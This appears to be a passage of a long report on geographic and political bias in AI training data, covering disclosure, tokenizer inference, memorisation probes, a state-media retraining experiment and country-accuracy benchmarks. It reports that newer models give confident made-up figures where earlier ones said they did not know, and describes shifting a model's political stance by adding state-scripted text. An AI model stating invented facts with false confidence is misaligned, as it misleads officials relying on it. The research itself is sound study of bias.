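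Another measure of openness, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in December 2025. The mean was 41, down 17 points in a year. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some of the fall may be due to stricter indicators, which the researchers had revised that year. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power they used for training. IBM scored 95, which suggests that other companies could disclose far more. The index came out before the largest developers published their EU summaries, but the low grades for those summaries suggest that a new edition would show only a modest improvement on data.

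### What came out in court

Lawsuits over books have produced more specific facts, because courts can make companies hand over internal records. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says only that some of the data came from "acquired physical texts". A judge gave more detail in a June 2025 order, writing that Anthropic downloaded books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

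In a separate case that month, another federal judge wrote that Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis and Anna's Archive, which indexes several shadow libraries. Books1 and Books2, two collections OpenAI used to train GPT-3, are harder to examine because the company deleted them, according to court filings unsealed in 2024.

A download does not prove that a company trained a particular model on the book. The order against Anthropic described a general library from which the company selected different sets for training. The public list of titles is also a poor basis for estimating how many books came from each country. It comes from Anthropic's settlement of claims over pirated books and has about 480,000 titles, but it covers only books with a timely registration at the United States Copyright Office. A Kenyan novel that was never registered there would be missing even if Anthropic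 had downloaded it. An estimate of the American share based on this list would therefore probably be too high.

As of August 2026, the Dublin researchers found that no company's summary mentioned a data source at issue in a lawsuit over AI training.

### Inferring languages from a tokenizer

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into units called tokens. Some companies publish their tokenizers but keep their training data secret. Most tokenizers are built with a standard method that leaves traces of the source text in them.

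The method starts with single characters or bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new unit and repeats this many thousands of times. The ordered list of merges records which pair was most common at each step.

Suppose the sample contained only English and Indonesian, and a share *p* of it was English. One pair of letters occurs 20 times per thousand in English and 5 times in Indonesian. Another occurs 10 times in English and 25 times in Indonesian. If the tokenizer merged the first pair before the second, the first must have been at least as common in the mixture:

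20*p* + 5(1 − *p*) ≥ 10*p* + 25(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* ≥ 2/3, so at least two-thirds of the sample was English. Each further merge adds a constraint, and thousands of them can narrow *p* to a small range.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Data Mixture Inference*. They first tested it on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures, and it recovered the proportions accurately. They then applied it to commercial tokenizers and estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, far more than for OpenAI's earlier models.

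A model's tokenizer may not reflect its training data, because a company can build the tokenizer from different text. GPT-4o is probably an example. When it came out in 2024, a researcher listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in its tokenizer, and nearly all were phrases from gambling or pornography sites. OpenAI may well have removed such pages before training the model.

Even a perfect estimate would describe languages, not countries. The method might distinguish American from British spelling, but Nigerian, Indian and Australian writers also use British spelling.

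### Testing what a model has memorised

Models sometimes learn passages word for word, especially ones that appear many times in the training data. In a memorisation probe, researchers give the model the start of a distinctive passage and check whether it produces the rest. If the wording is unusual enough, a correct completion is good evidence that the passage was in the training data.

Waight, Yang and colleagues used this method in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026) to look for Chinese government messaging. They collected distinctive phrases from media that the Chinese state scripts or curates, then gave commercial models the first half of each. The models produced the expected second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from general Chinese web pages in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus.

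The team ran those tests in 2023 and 2024 and later repeated them on newer models, using 2,000 phrases, half from state media and half from the general web. The newer models completed far more phrases of both kinds, and still completed those from state media at least as often as those from the web. Because both rates rose, the increase probably reflects larger models memorising more of everything, and does not show that developers added more state media to the training data.

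This is strong evidence that commercial models learned from text shaped by a developing country's government, which would mean the corpora do not contain only wealthy countries' viewpoints. But few other developing countries have a state press as large and as widely reprinted as China's.

A completion rate depends on repetition and distinctive wording as well as the volume of state media text, so a rate of 10% does not mean that state media makes up 10% of the corpus. In CulturaX, which Waight and colleagues could search directly, 1.64% of Chinese documents matched state media. A correct completion also does not identify the source, because the model may have learned an official slogan from a foreign newspaper that quoted it.

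A model's failure to complete a passage proves even less. A speech by Kiribati's delegation that appears on one web page could be in the corpus without the model memorising it. Developers can also prevent memorisation. When the Swiss institute trained Apertus, it excluded roughly every fiftieth token from the prediction targets so that the model would not learn to reproduce long passages. A probe that relies on long passages could therefore miss documents that are in the corpus.

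Researchers could still use probes to compare sources on ocean policy. They could take equally distinctive passages from European and African statements at the high seas treaty negotiations, match them by length and number of copies online, and compare how often the model completes each side's passages. A large gap would suggest that the company had collected or kept less of one side's text. Enough matching passages would be difficult to find, since many statements appear online only once or not at all.

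### Extrapolating from open corpora

The remaining approach is to assume that undisclosed training data resembles public datasets. This is reasonable for at least part of the data, since OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source. In C4, a public dataset built from Common Crawl, the share of pages hosted in the United States was roughly 12 times the country's share of the world population. A developer that started from Common Crawl would have to discard most US-hosted pages to remove an imbalance that large, and none of the companies describes doing so.

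OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and sites that block one company's crawler do not always block another's. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites barred OpenAI's crawler in 2025 and 9.1% barred Anthropic's. Among the thousand most visited sites, about a quarter barred OpenAI's. Both companies also use private datasets and conversations with users, and neither has published where these come from.

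AI-generated text makes the comparison even harder. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write training text for GPT-6 Astra, and says it also uses specialised models to add material in languages and subjects where data is scarce. If one of these models writes a page in Swahili, the corpus contains more Swahili but no more writing by Kenyans or Tanzanians, and any opinions on the page come from the model and its instructions. Public corpora can't be used to determine how much of this text there is.

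Open corpora therefore indicate that wealthy countries' share of the text very likely exceeds their share of the world's population, at least among the web pages in these models' training data. They do not provide enough information to estimate the size of the gap for GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

### If a company published its list of websites

Suppose a company followed the EU form literally. It crawled a million websites and published the names of the 100,000 that supplied the most text. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

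A researcher could start by assigning each site to a country, using its web-address ending, registration record and contact page. If 70,000 belonged to organisations in developed countries, 20,000 to organisations in developing ones and 10,000 were impossible to place, developed countries would run 70–80% of the listed sites. That would be roughly five times their share of the world's population, which is about 15%.

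That figure counts each website once, however much text it supplied, so a patent database counts the same as a village newsletter. The form does not require companies to report how much text came from each site. Suppose the company volunteered this too, and the listed sites supplied 80% of the crawled text, with 75% of that text coming from developed countries. Text known to come from developed countries would then make up 60% of the whole crawl (0.80 × 0.75). The 20% from unlisted sites could come from anywhere, so the true share would be between 60% and 80%.

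The crawl is also only part of the corpus. If it made up half, and Common Crawl, books, private data and AI-generated text made up the rest, the known share from developed countries would fall to 30%. Another 60% of the corpus would be of unknown origin, so the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Estimates from open corpora could narrow the range for the Common Crawl portion, but not for private or AI-generated text.

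The list would be more useful for checking individual sources. A researcher interested in ocean policy could look for the websites of the Pacific Islands Forum, the African Union and the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. Most websites are small, so an organisation with thousands of documents online might well make the top 10%. If an organisation's site was missing from the list, the company could still have the organisation's documents from Common Crawl or from copies on other sites.

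The UN's website would probably be on the list, and it is one of the most important sources on the high seas treaty. It belongs to no country and carries statements from both developed and developing countries. To find out how much of the text expressed each side's position, a researcher would need the pages the company kept, which the EU form does not require.

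## How does a lopsided corpus become a lopsided answer?

Knowing every page in a corpus is not enough to predict how a model will answer a policy question. Models learn rare facts poorly and tend to repeat the most common framing of a subject. The wording of the prompt and the developer's post-training can weaken, strengthen or reverse that tendency. Researchers have tested all of these effects, though mostly on subjects other than international negotiations.

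### Rarely mentioned facts

A rare fact changes a model's internal connections very little during pretraining, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* explains that later training on more common text can overwrite those changes. Guessing something typical can also reduce the model's prediction error more than learning the rare fact would. If the name of Kiribati's fisheries minister appears only twice in the corpus, a model may do better on average by predicting a common Pacific surname. An official who asks for the minister's name could then get a plausible but made-up one.

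The names of rarely mentioned countries can themselves be harder for a model to learn. Tokenizers keep common words whole but split rare ones into fragments, so the model has to learn that the fragments form one name. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) studies BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. In BERT, "Uzbekistan" is a single token but "Eswatini" takes at least four.

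Zhou and colleagues then took 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 134 countries, removed the country names, and had BERT guess them. It was right 42% of the time for countries that appeared often in its training text and 26% for those that appeared rarely. The ten countries that BERT guessed most often accounted for 25% of all guesses but were the right answer in only about 7% of the sentences. When the sentence was about the poorest country in the world, the guesses included China, India and Brazil.

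How often a country's name appeared in the training text correlated strongly with its GDP (r = 0.82). But GDP measures the size of an economy, so India ranks far above Norway. The correlation therefore shows an advantage for large economies, which only partly overlaps with one for developed countries. Extra training on sentences about 20 chosen countries raised accuracy for those countries by 13% and lowered it for the others by 3%.

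*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) examined whether larger models reduce the gap between countries. The researchers gave models nearly 40,000 place names and tried to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal across countries by the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

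Larger models can know more about poor countries even as their errors there grow relative to their errors for rich countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a larger model reduces the average error from 400 to 100 kilometres for places in France and from 800 to 400 kilometres for places in Fiji. It is more accurate for both countries, but its error for Fiji is now four times the French error instead of twice. The measured errors were smaller for countries whose names appeared more often in the training corpus, but the correlation was fairly weak, and for the smallest model it was not statistically significant.

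Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, but later research has mostly found similar gaps. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable events around the world. Their accuracy for a country correlated with its GDP (0.77 when the questions were in the country's own language) and with its score on the Human Development Index, which reflects living standards per person. *ListQA* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers are lists. Models of every size and family did worst on African and Asian subjects, so scale has not closed the gap. But 78% of the questions concerned North America, which leaves small samples for other continents, and the models did surprisingly well on South America.

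A country's share of the training text matters less when a simple rule gives the answer. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested reasoning about times in different cities. Llama 3 70B did best on questions involving African countries, and accuracy showed no clear pattern by income. One possible reason is that most African countries do not change their clocks in summer, which makes the calculation easier.

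Models also predict public opinion less accurately in poorer countries. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared models' predictions with answers to the World Values Survey in 59 countries and found the predictions more accurate for wealthier and more technologically advanced ones. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found the same pattern for opinion on climate policy, although GDP per person explained only 11–27% of the variation in error. An official who uses a model to learn what people in another country want would, on average, get a less accurate answer about a poor country than about a rich one.

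### How the commonest framing becomes the default

A model can learn several correct answers and still give the same one every time. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses the start of the school year as an example. "September" is right for the United States but wrong for Japan. The corpus probably contains both countries' dates, but a question that names no country does nothing to make the rarer date more likely.

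*DiSCo* (2026) measured such defaults for culture. When not told to favour any culture, six models chose British or American options about 35% of the time. An even split among the dozen or so cultures would have given those two about 17%. Ethiopia and northern Nigeria were among the cultures the models chose least.

A stylised calculation shows how this could affect policy answers. Suppose that 90% of the relevant passages in a corpus praise a treaty and 10% criticise it. If a model gives praise a probability of *q*, its average prediction error during pretraining is

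−0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*)

The average loss is smallest, at about 0.33, when *q* = 0.9. At *q* = 0.99 it rises to 0.47, because the model incurs a large penalty whenever a critical passage appears. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to match the proportions in the corpus, not to exaggerate them.

The exaggeration can come later, when software picks an answer from these probabilities. A setting called temperature (*T*) controls how strongly the software favours likely options. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, and one answer in ten criticises the treaty. At 0.5, the software squares 0.9 and 0.1 to get 0.81 and 0.01. After rescaling, the probability of praise is 0.81 ÷ 0.82, or about 99%, and it rises to 100% if the software always picks the most likely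 answer.

Some systems also discard unlikely options before picking. One common method starts with the most likely option and adds the next most likely until their combined probability reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 90%, praise alone reaches it, so the software discards the criticism, even at a temperature of 1.

Real models pick one token at a time and often describe both sides, so no chatbot works exactly like this. But early choices affect later ones, so an answer that opens by calling the treaty a landmark is more likely to continue with praise. The 90% refers to what the passages say about the treaty, not who wrote them.

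In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) had small models write sentences, linked the people and places in them to countries, and compared the results with news articles. They reported that the models amplify the most prominent countries. In all eight languages, the ten most prominent countries had a larger share of mentions in the generated text than in the news. The United States accounted for about 11.5% of mentions.

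This is weak evidence that models exaggerate their training data. The news articles were not part of that data, which may have focused even more on America. Faisal and Anastasopoulos also kept the sentences that the models rated most probable. This works much like a low temperature and could have produced the amplification by itself.

### How a prompt shifts the odds

Naming a perspective in a prompt can change a model's default answer, because some phrases appear more often near one position than the other. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 passages about a treaty are favourable and 100 are critical, and that the phrase "developing countries argue" appears in 60% of the critical passages and 5% of the favourable ones. The phrase then appears in 60 critical passages and 45 favourable ones. If a user's prompt includes the phrase and the model follows these proportions, 60 out of 105 answers, or 57%,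 will be critical, although only 10% of all the passages are.

If only 10 of the 1,000 passages are critical, the phrase appears in 6 critical passages and about 50 favourable ones, so 11% of answers are critical. The table shows how these shares change with temperature.

| How the software picks | Critical answers, no perspective named | Critical answers, perspective named | Perspective named, but only 1% of text is critical |
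|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 10% | 57% | 11% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4% | 60% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1% | 64% | 1% |
| Always the likeliest | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature makes whichever position is already most likely, given the prompt, even more likely. In this example, a delegate who asks for developing countries' objections would get them if the corpus contains enough critical text. An official who asks for a neutral summary, without knowing that objections exist, probably wouldn't see them.

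Mukherjee and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test of geography in training data. They trained 33 small models from scratch on English-language news from four continents, and later two larger ones. They then wrote 1,700 pairs of identically worded questions whose correct answers differed between two countries, and supplied the country separately. When given the country, the larger models, with 3 billion adjustable connections, switched correctly between the two answers in 21% of pairs. This rose to 24% when the training articles carried labels giving their web address, country and continent. In a related test, the address alone provided most of the benefit, which suggests that developers lose useful information when they reduce web pages to plain text.

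A switching rate of 24% is low, but these models are tiny by current standards. The rate without labels was only 6% in models a third of the size, so leading models probably do much better. The result on missing text is more likely to apply to leading models. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent out of the training data, the models became worse at predicting news from that continent, and labels did not make up for the loss. The same problem appears in the last column of the table, where naming a perspective has little effect because the corpus contains almost no text written from it.

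The language of a prompt can also affect which text the model draws on. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared questions about local knowledge in English and in 13 other languages. After adjusting for models' weaker command of those languages, it found that the local language gave better access to local knowledge in 98% of cases. Without that adjustment, English still did better on average than the languages with the least text. An official who speaks one of those languages may therefore have to choose between fluent answers in English and better access to local knowledge. Jian and colleagues also found that prompting in a population's own language generally made predictions of its opinions more accurate, but not in every model.

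*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the prompt's language had much less effect. It mapped how models rated countries on qualities such as credibility, and the maps looked much the same for prompts in English, Russian and Chinese. Western industrialised countries rated well on credibility and resilience in all three languages. However, a visual comparison of world maps could easily miss a large change for one country.

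### An experiment with Chinese state media

The best evidence that adding text to a corpus changes a model's stance comes from Waight and colleagues, who also used memorisation probes to show that commercial models had learned from Chinese state media. In CulturaX, they found that up to 24% of the Chinese documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions matched state media, compared with under 2% of all Chinese documents. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other sites had copied the government's wording, so a count of websites would miss most of it.

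To test how such text affects answers, the team used Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta with very little Chinese text in its corpus. They continued its pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents, with up to 64,000 in each:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX

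Each version and the original model then went through the same post-training in English. For each of 144 prompts about China, GPT-4o compared the version's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

If the extra documents had made no difference, the new version would have won about half of these comparisons. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it won nearly 80% when the prompts were in Chinese. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. Since the matched news covered similar events, the scripted articles probably had a larger effect because of how they described those events. In one example, the original model answered that China is an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy.

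The effect also appeared in other languages. It was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, the same order as the number of tokens each shares with the simplified Chinese of the articles. Answers in English changed too. Text in one language can therefore influence people who use the model in another, though usually less strongly.

The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in an ordinary corpus. The articles came at the end of Llama 2's pretraining, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text. The training data also contained little other Chinese text to balance them. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

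Because the researchers could not retrain commercial models, they looked for the same pattern in the models' answers. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each question had been asked in, chose the answer more favourable to China. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions about other subjects.

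The team then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for its larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

Finally, they compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. They tested four models with about 134 prompts per country, in both the national language and English. In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. This is only a correlation, but it held when Spanish or Chinese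 replaced English as the baseline. Waight and colleagues later repeated the audits on newer models and found the same pattern.

Together, these studies support the argument's third condition, that pretraining passes viewpoints from text to model. They do not test whether models lean toward developed countries. The audits measure differences between languages, so they would not detect a lean if answers about a treaty favoured developed countries equally in English and Chinese. The questions also concerned governments and their leaders, and a model's answers could favour a government without favouring its position on benefit-sharing.

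State media is also unusually effective at shaping a model's answers. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, uses consistent phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and mostly confined to one country. Developed countries produce a lot of text about the ocean, but it comes from thousands of ministries, newspapers and universities that often disagree, and much of it is in English, which dozens of countries share. The experiment also shows that a developing country's government, in this case China's, can shape answers if it publishes enough.

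Researchers could test the effect of training data directly by continuing to pretrain one copy of a model on developed countries' statements about the high seas treaty and another on developing countries' statements, then comparing their answers. Nobody appears to have done this. Tests of how models vote on General Assembly resolutions come closer to the subject, but they measure only the answers.

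### Political stances in open training data

Ceron and colleagues, who found the 0.88 correlation between stances in training data and in models' answers, looked at policy issues more broadly. They chose three model families whose corpora do not overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main corpus and up to about 250,000 from each of the other datasets, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text.

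Two language models first sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. About 5.4% of pretraining documents took a political side, and left-leaning ones were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. A third model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether documents supported or opposed positions on eight issues:

- environmental protection
- social welfare
- a liberal society
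- liberal economic policy
- open foreign policy
- law and order
- restrictive financial policy
- restrictive migration policy

Human annotators labelled 200 documents to check this step. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.81 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

For each issue, Ceron and colleagues subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total. If 90 documents support a policy and 10 oppose it, the score is 0.8. They scored the models in a similar way, by how often the models agreed with the European questionnaire statements. To reduce the effect of wording, they phrased each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each.

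The correlation between the two scores was 0.91–0.96 at every stage of Olmo 3's training and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue.

A harder problem is that the pretraining corpora resemble one another. Their stances correlated at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2's answers would probably match Pythia's corpus nearly as well as its own. The study therefore cannot show that each model learned its stances from its own data. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its corpus is also little help in judging whether the model amplifies them, because a model whose stances were all twice as strong as its corpus's would still correlate with it perfectly.

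Both the documents and the models favoured stronger environmental protection, which could make a model more favourable to a treaty on marine biodiversity. That would not necessarily be a lean toward developed countries, since many small island states also want strong protection. Researchers who counted only praise for the treaty could easily mistake support for environmental protection for a lean toward developed countries.

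### What post-training changes

Post-training appears to have strengthened Olmo 3's existing stances. Left-leaning documents were 4.5 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones in its post-training data, although a smaller share of that data was political. On five of the eight issues, the sample answers that developers used had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora. Ceron and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers used post-training to make models less left-leaning, though only slightly.

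Post-training can also make answers about obscure subjects less informative. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, the ratings that developers use mostly concern common subjects and penalise mistakes. The model learns to hedge or give a generic answer when a question is obscure. That could make it less likely to invent a fact about Kiribati, but also less likely to give a correct one it has learned.

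Evidence on whether post-training reduces geographic bias is mixed. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked ten models 100 questions in which they had to choose between regions with no reason to prefer one. Bias scores ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper suggests that post-training may explain the lower scores, but the models also differ in their pretraining data. Learning not to pick a region in such a test is also much easier than giving a balanced account of a negotiation. Jian and colleagues tested post-training more directly and found that training on people's or AI models' preferences did not consistently make predictions of opinion more accurate or more equal across countries.

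In these studies, the two models that differ most come from developers in different countries. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of their prompts. DeepSeek may have used more Chinese text in pretraining, post-trained the model to comply with Chinese rules, or both. A developer's location affects the training data it chooses, the languages it supports and the rules it applies to answers, and outsiders can rarely separate these effects when companies do not disclose their choices. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes the same difficulty in a comparison of models from several regions.

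## What do models get wrong or leave out about poorer countries?

In tests, language models usually answer factual questions less accurately about poorer countries than about richer ones. One large benchmark from 2026 found the opposite, probably because of the questions it used. Fewer studies have looked at what models leave out. Those that did found that chatbots gave little space to Indigenous knowledge, to experts from poor countries and to African critics of mainstream development economics. None of these studies examined training data, so they cannot show that it caused the omissions.

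### National statistics

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) found that models make 1.5 times as much error about Sub-Saharan Africa as about North America. It asked 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, for 11 World Bank statistics such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. The World Bank has figures for about 200 countries on each statistic, which made 2,225 questions per model.

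The error is the difference between the model's answer and the true figure, divided by the larger of the two. If the true figure is 50 and the model answers 40, the error is 0.2. The average error was 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa and 0.316 for North America. The World Bank's North America contains only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, but Europe and Central Asia had almost the same average (0.321). Error also rose steadily as income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions.

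The World Bank publishes the same statistics for nearly every country, so a shortage of published figures cannot explain this. But newspapers and textbooks repeat Germany's unemployment rate far more often than Chad's, and models learn facts poorly when they are rarely repeated. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that training data plays a large role, though they did not test this.

One of their own results fits poorly with that explanation. Large economies appear far more often in training text, but a country's error correlated only weakly with its GDP (r = −0.19) and its population (−0.14). It correlated more strongly with GDP per employed person (−0.40). However, a few countries are so much larger than the rest that a simple correlation could understate the effect of size.

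The error measure may also have widened the gap, because it counts the same absolute error as larger when the true value is small. Emissions per person, which were among the statistics with the largest gaps between countries, are close to zero in the poorest countries. An answer of 0.2 tonnes when the true value is 0.1 counts as an error of 0.5, while an answer of 15 tonnes when the true value is 14 counts as 0.07.

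### A benchmark on which Africa scored higher than Europe

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) reported the reverse pattern. The benchmark covers 18 indicators, including the number of AI research papers from a country, the AI laws it passed in 2023 and the computing power used to train its models. Hung asked four models that anyone can download about roughly 2,990 combinations of country, indicator and year, wording each question in three ways, for a total of 35,880 answers. Answers within 10% of the true figure counted as correct.

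Only 27.4% of answers were correct. The share was 35.1% for Africa, 30.2% for the Americas, 28.1% for Asia, 24.4% for Europe and 23.5% for Oceania. All four models did better on what Hung calls the Global South.

| Model | Developer's country | Correct, Global North | Correct, Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 29.7% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 25.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 19.6% | 30.6% |
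| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 11.0% | 15.9% |

Hung did not divide countries more finely by income, so these figures do not separate the poorest countries from middle-income ones such as Brazil.

Hung doubts that the models know more about poorer countries, and suggests that the 10% rule favours small numbers. In Hung's example, a model that answers 40 papers when the truth is 44 is correct, while one that answers 12,000 when the truth is 15,000 is wrong. But the example doesn't show a bias towards small numbers, because the second answer is off by 20% and the first by only 9%. Easy points more likely come from questions whose true answer is zero. The indicator for AI laws covers 124 countries, most of which passed none in 2023, so a model that always answered zero would usually be right. Accuracy was highest (42.2%) on regulation, the group of questions that includes this indicator.

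Hung's other explanation, that countries did not all get the same questions, is more convincing. Figures on computing power and model size exist for only about two dozen countries, mainly the United States, China and some wealthy ones. The models correctly answered 1.8% of the questions about these figures. Suppose a model answers 50% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones correctly, regardless of country. If 80% of the questions about poor countries are easy, but only 40% of those about rich countries are, the model scores 41% on poor countries and 23% on rich ones.

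Even after Hung adjusted for the broad theme of each question, the odds of a wrong figure were about half as high for Africa as for Europe. But one theme can combine an index that covers 198 countries with a business survey that covers 34, so this adjustment does not make the countries comparable. It would be fairer to compare African and European countries on the same indicator, such as the number of AI research papers, which is available for 171 countries.

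Wording affected accuracy almost as much as region did. Hung found that the models were correct 23.5% of the time when asked directly for a number and 31.7% of the time when asked how the country compared with its regional average. A comparative answer often contains two figures, so the scoring program may have had more chances to find a match.

The models in the benchmark gave a wrong figure in 71.8% of answers and said they did not know in fewer than 0.1%. Hung's earlier study, *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026), found that Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, refused far more often, especially on questions about Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Latin America and Pacific island states. Only 11.4% of its answers contained a specific fact, and Hung did not check whether those facts were true. Those questions were about 2025, after the model's training had ended, so a refusal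 was the right answer. The newer models rarely give one, so an official who gets a precise number from them has no warning that it may be made up.

### Newer tests, with and without search

Other tests on recent models mostly had results similar to those of Moayeri and colleagues. *TiEBe*, which tested GPT-4.1 and other models, found that accuracy on events was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 of 22 countries than for the United States. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it was 41 points lower.

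In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and three open models on a representative sample drawn from 46,060 questions about places in 201 countries and territories, such as how far apart two towns are or which district a village is in. They adjusted their results so that each income group had the same mix of question types, which avoided the main weakness of Hung's comparison.

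All four models scored 1.0 to 5.8 percentage points higher on high-income countries when they answered from memory. The gap is small partly because the models got so few questions right about any country. The open models answered less than 5% of questions correctly and Gemini 22.7%, while always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 28.8%.

Böckling and colleagues then gave the models the facts needed for each answer, along with a tool for calculations. The gap grew to between 4.4 and 9.0 points, even though the models no longer had to remember anything about the places. But the facts came from map databases, which supplied about twice as many for a question about a high-income country. Scarce published information could therefore cause a gap even if the training data were perfectly balanced. The researchers could not tell how much of the gap came from having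 fewer facts and how much from the models' lack of familiarity with the places.

Web search seems to help when the same information is online for every country. Moayeri and colleagues tested one model, from the company Cohere, both with and without search. Search cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02, which is about the gap that a random grouping of countries would produce. However, this was only one model, from 2023, and it was tested on figures that the World Bank makes publicly available online.

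Fact-checking is harder because it depends on local sources. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models judged claims from the Global North 29.5% more accurately than claims from the Global South, and that the gap widened when the models could search Wikipedia. Kerche and colleagues similarly found that models with web search returned fewer domestic news outlets than search engines did. Search would therefore probably help an official find Kiribati's population, but it may not help them find out what Kiribati's parliament decided about fishing licences last month. Repeating the World Bank test on a current model, with search on and off, would show how much of the original gap remains, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

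### Advice on environmental problems

Omissions are harder to detect than errors because there is no official list of what an answer should contain. Wijewickrema (2026), in *Myth, reality, or in between*, asked ChatGPT questions about 98 countries and found that its answers were about the same length for every region. Most ChatGPT users in an accompanying survey had noticed no geographical bias. Neither result is very reassuring, because an answer of normal length can still leave out an important position without users noticing.

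Wijewickrema also cites a study in which ChatGPT had no local information on environmental justice for 83% of the American counties tested. Many of these counties were poor or sparsely populated, so a model can cover some communities poorly even in a wealthy country that supplies a large share of its training data.

A study in *Environmental Research Letters* (2025), led by Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia, looked for omissions more systematically. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), the team wrote 14 questions about the evidence for an environmental problem, its causes, consequences and possible solutions, and applied them to nine problems, including biodiversity loss, fisheries decline, ocean acidification and marine plastic. Three researchers separately put every question to four chatbots, which produced 1,512 answers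 (14 × 9 × 4 × 3). They then coded the answers against a list of biases from earlier research and counted how often certain words appeared.

The chatbots mostly proposed modest changes, such as public education and cleaner technology. They relied on quantitative Western science and gave little attention to Indigenous and local knowledge. Yet van der Ven writes in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that they often mentioned Indigenous peoples' vulnerability to environmental damage. Indigenous people therefore appeared more as victims of environmental problems than as people who know how to manage them. Nearly all the answers left out the phrase "environmental justice". The chatbots also avoided proposing to dismantle colonialism or question endless economic growth, and they blamed governments far more than businesses or investors.

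The four chatbots were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2, all now obsolete. The newer ones were as biased as the older ones, but that comparison covers only a short period in 2023 and is weak evidence about current models.

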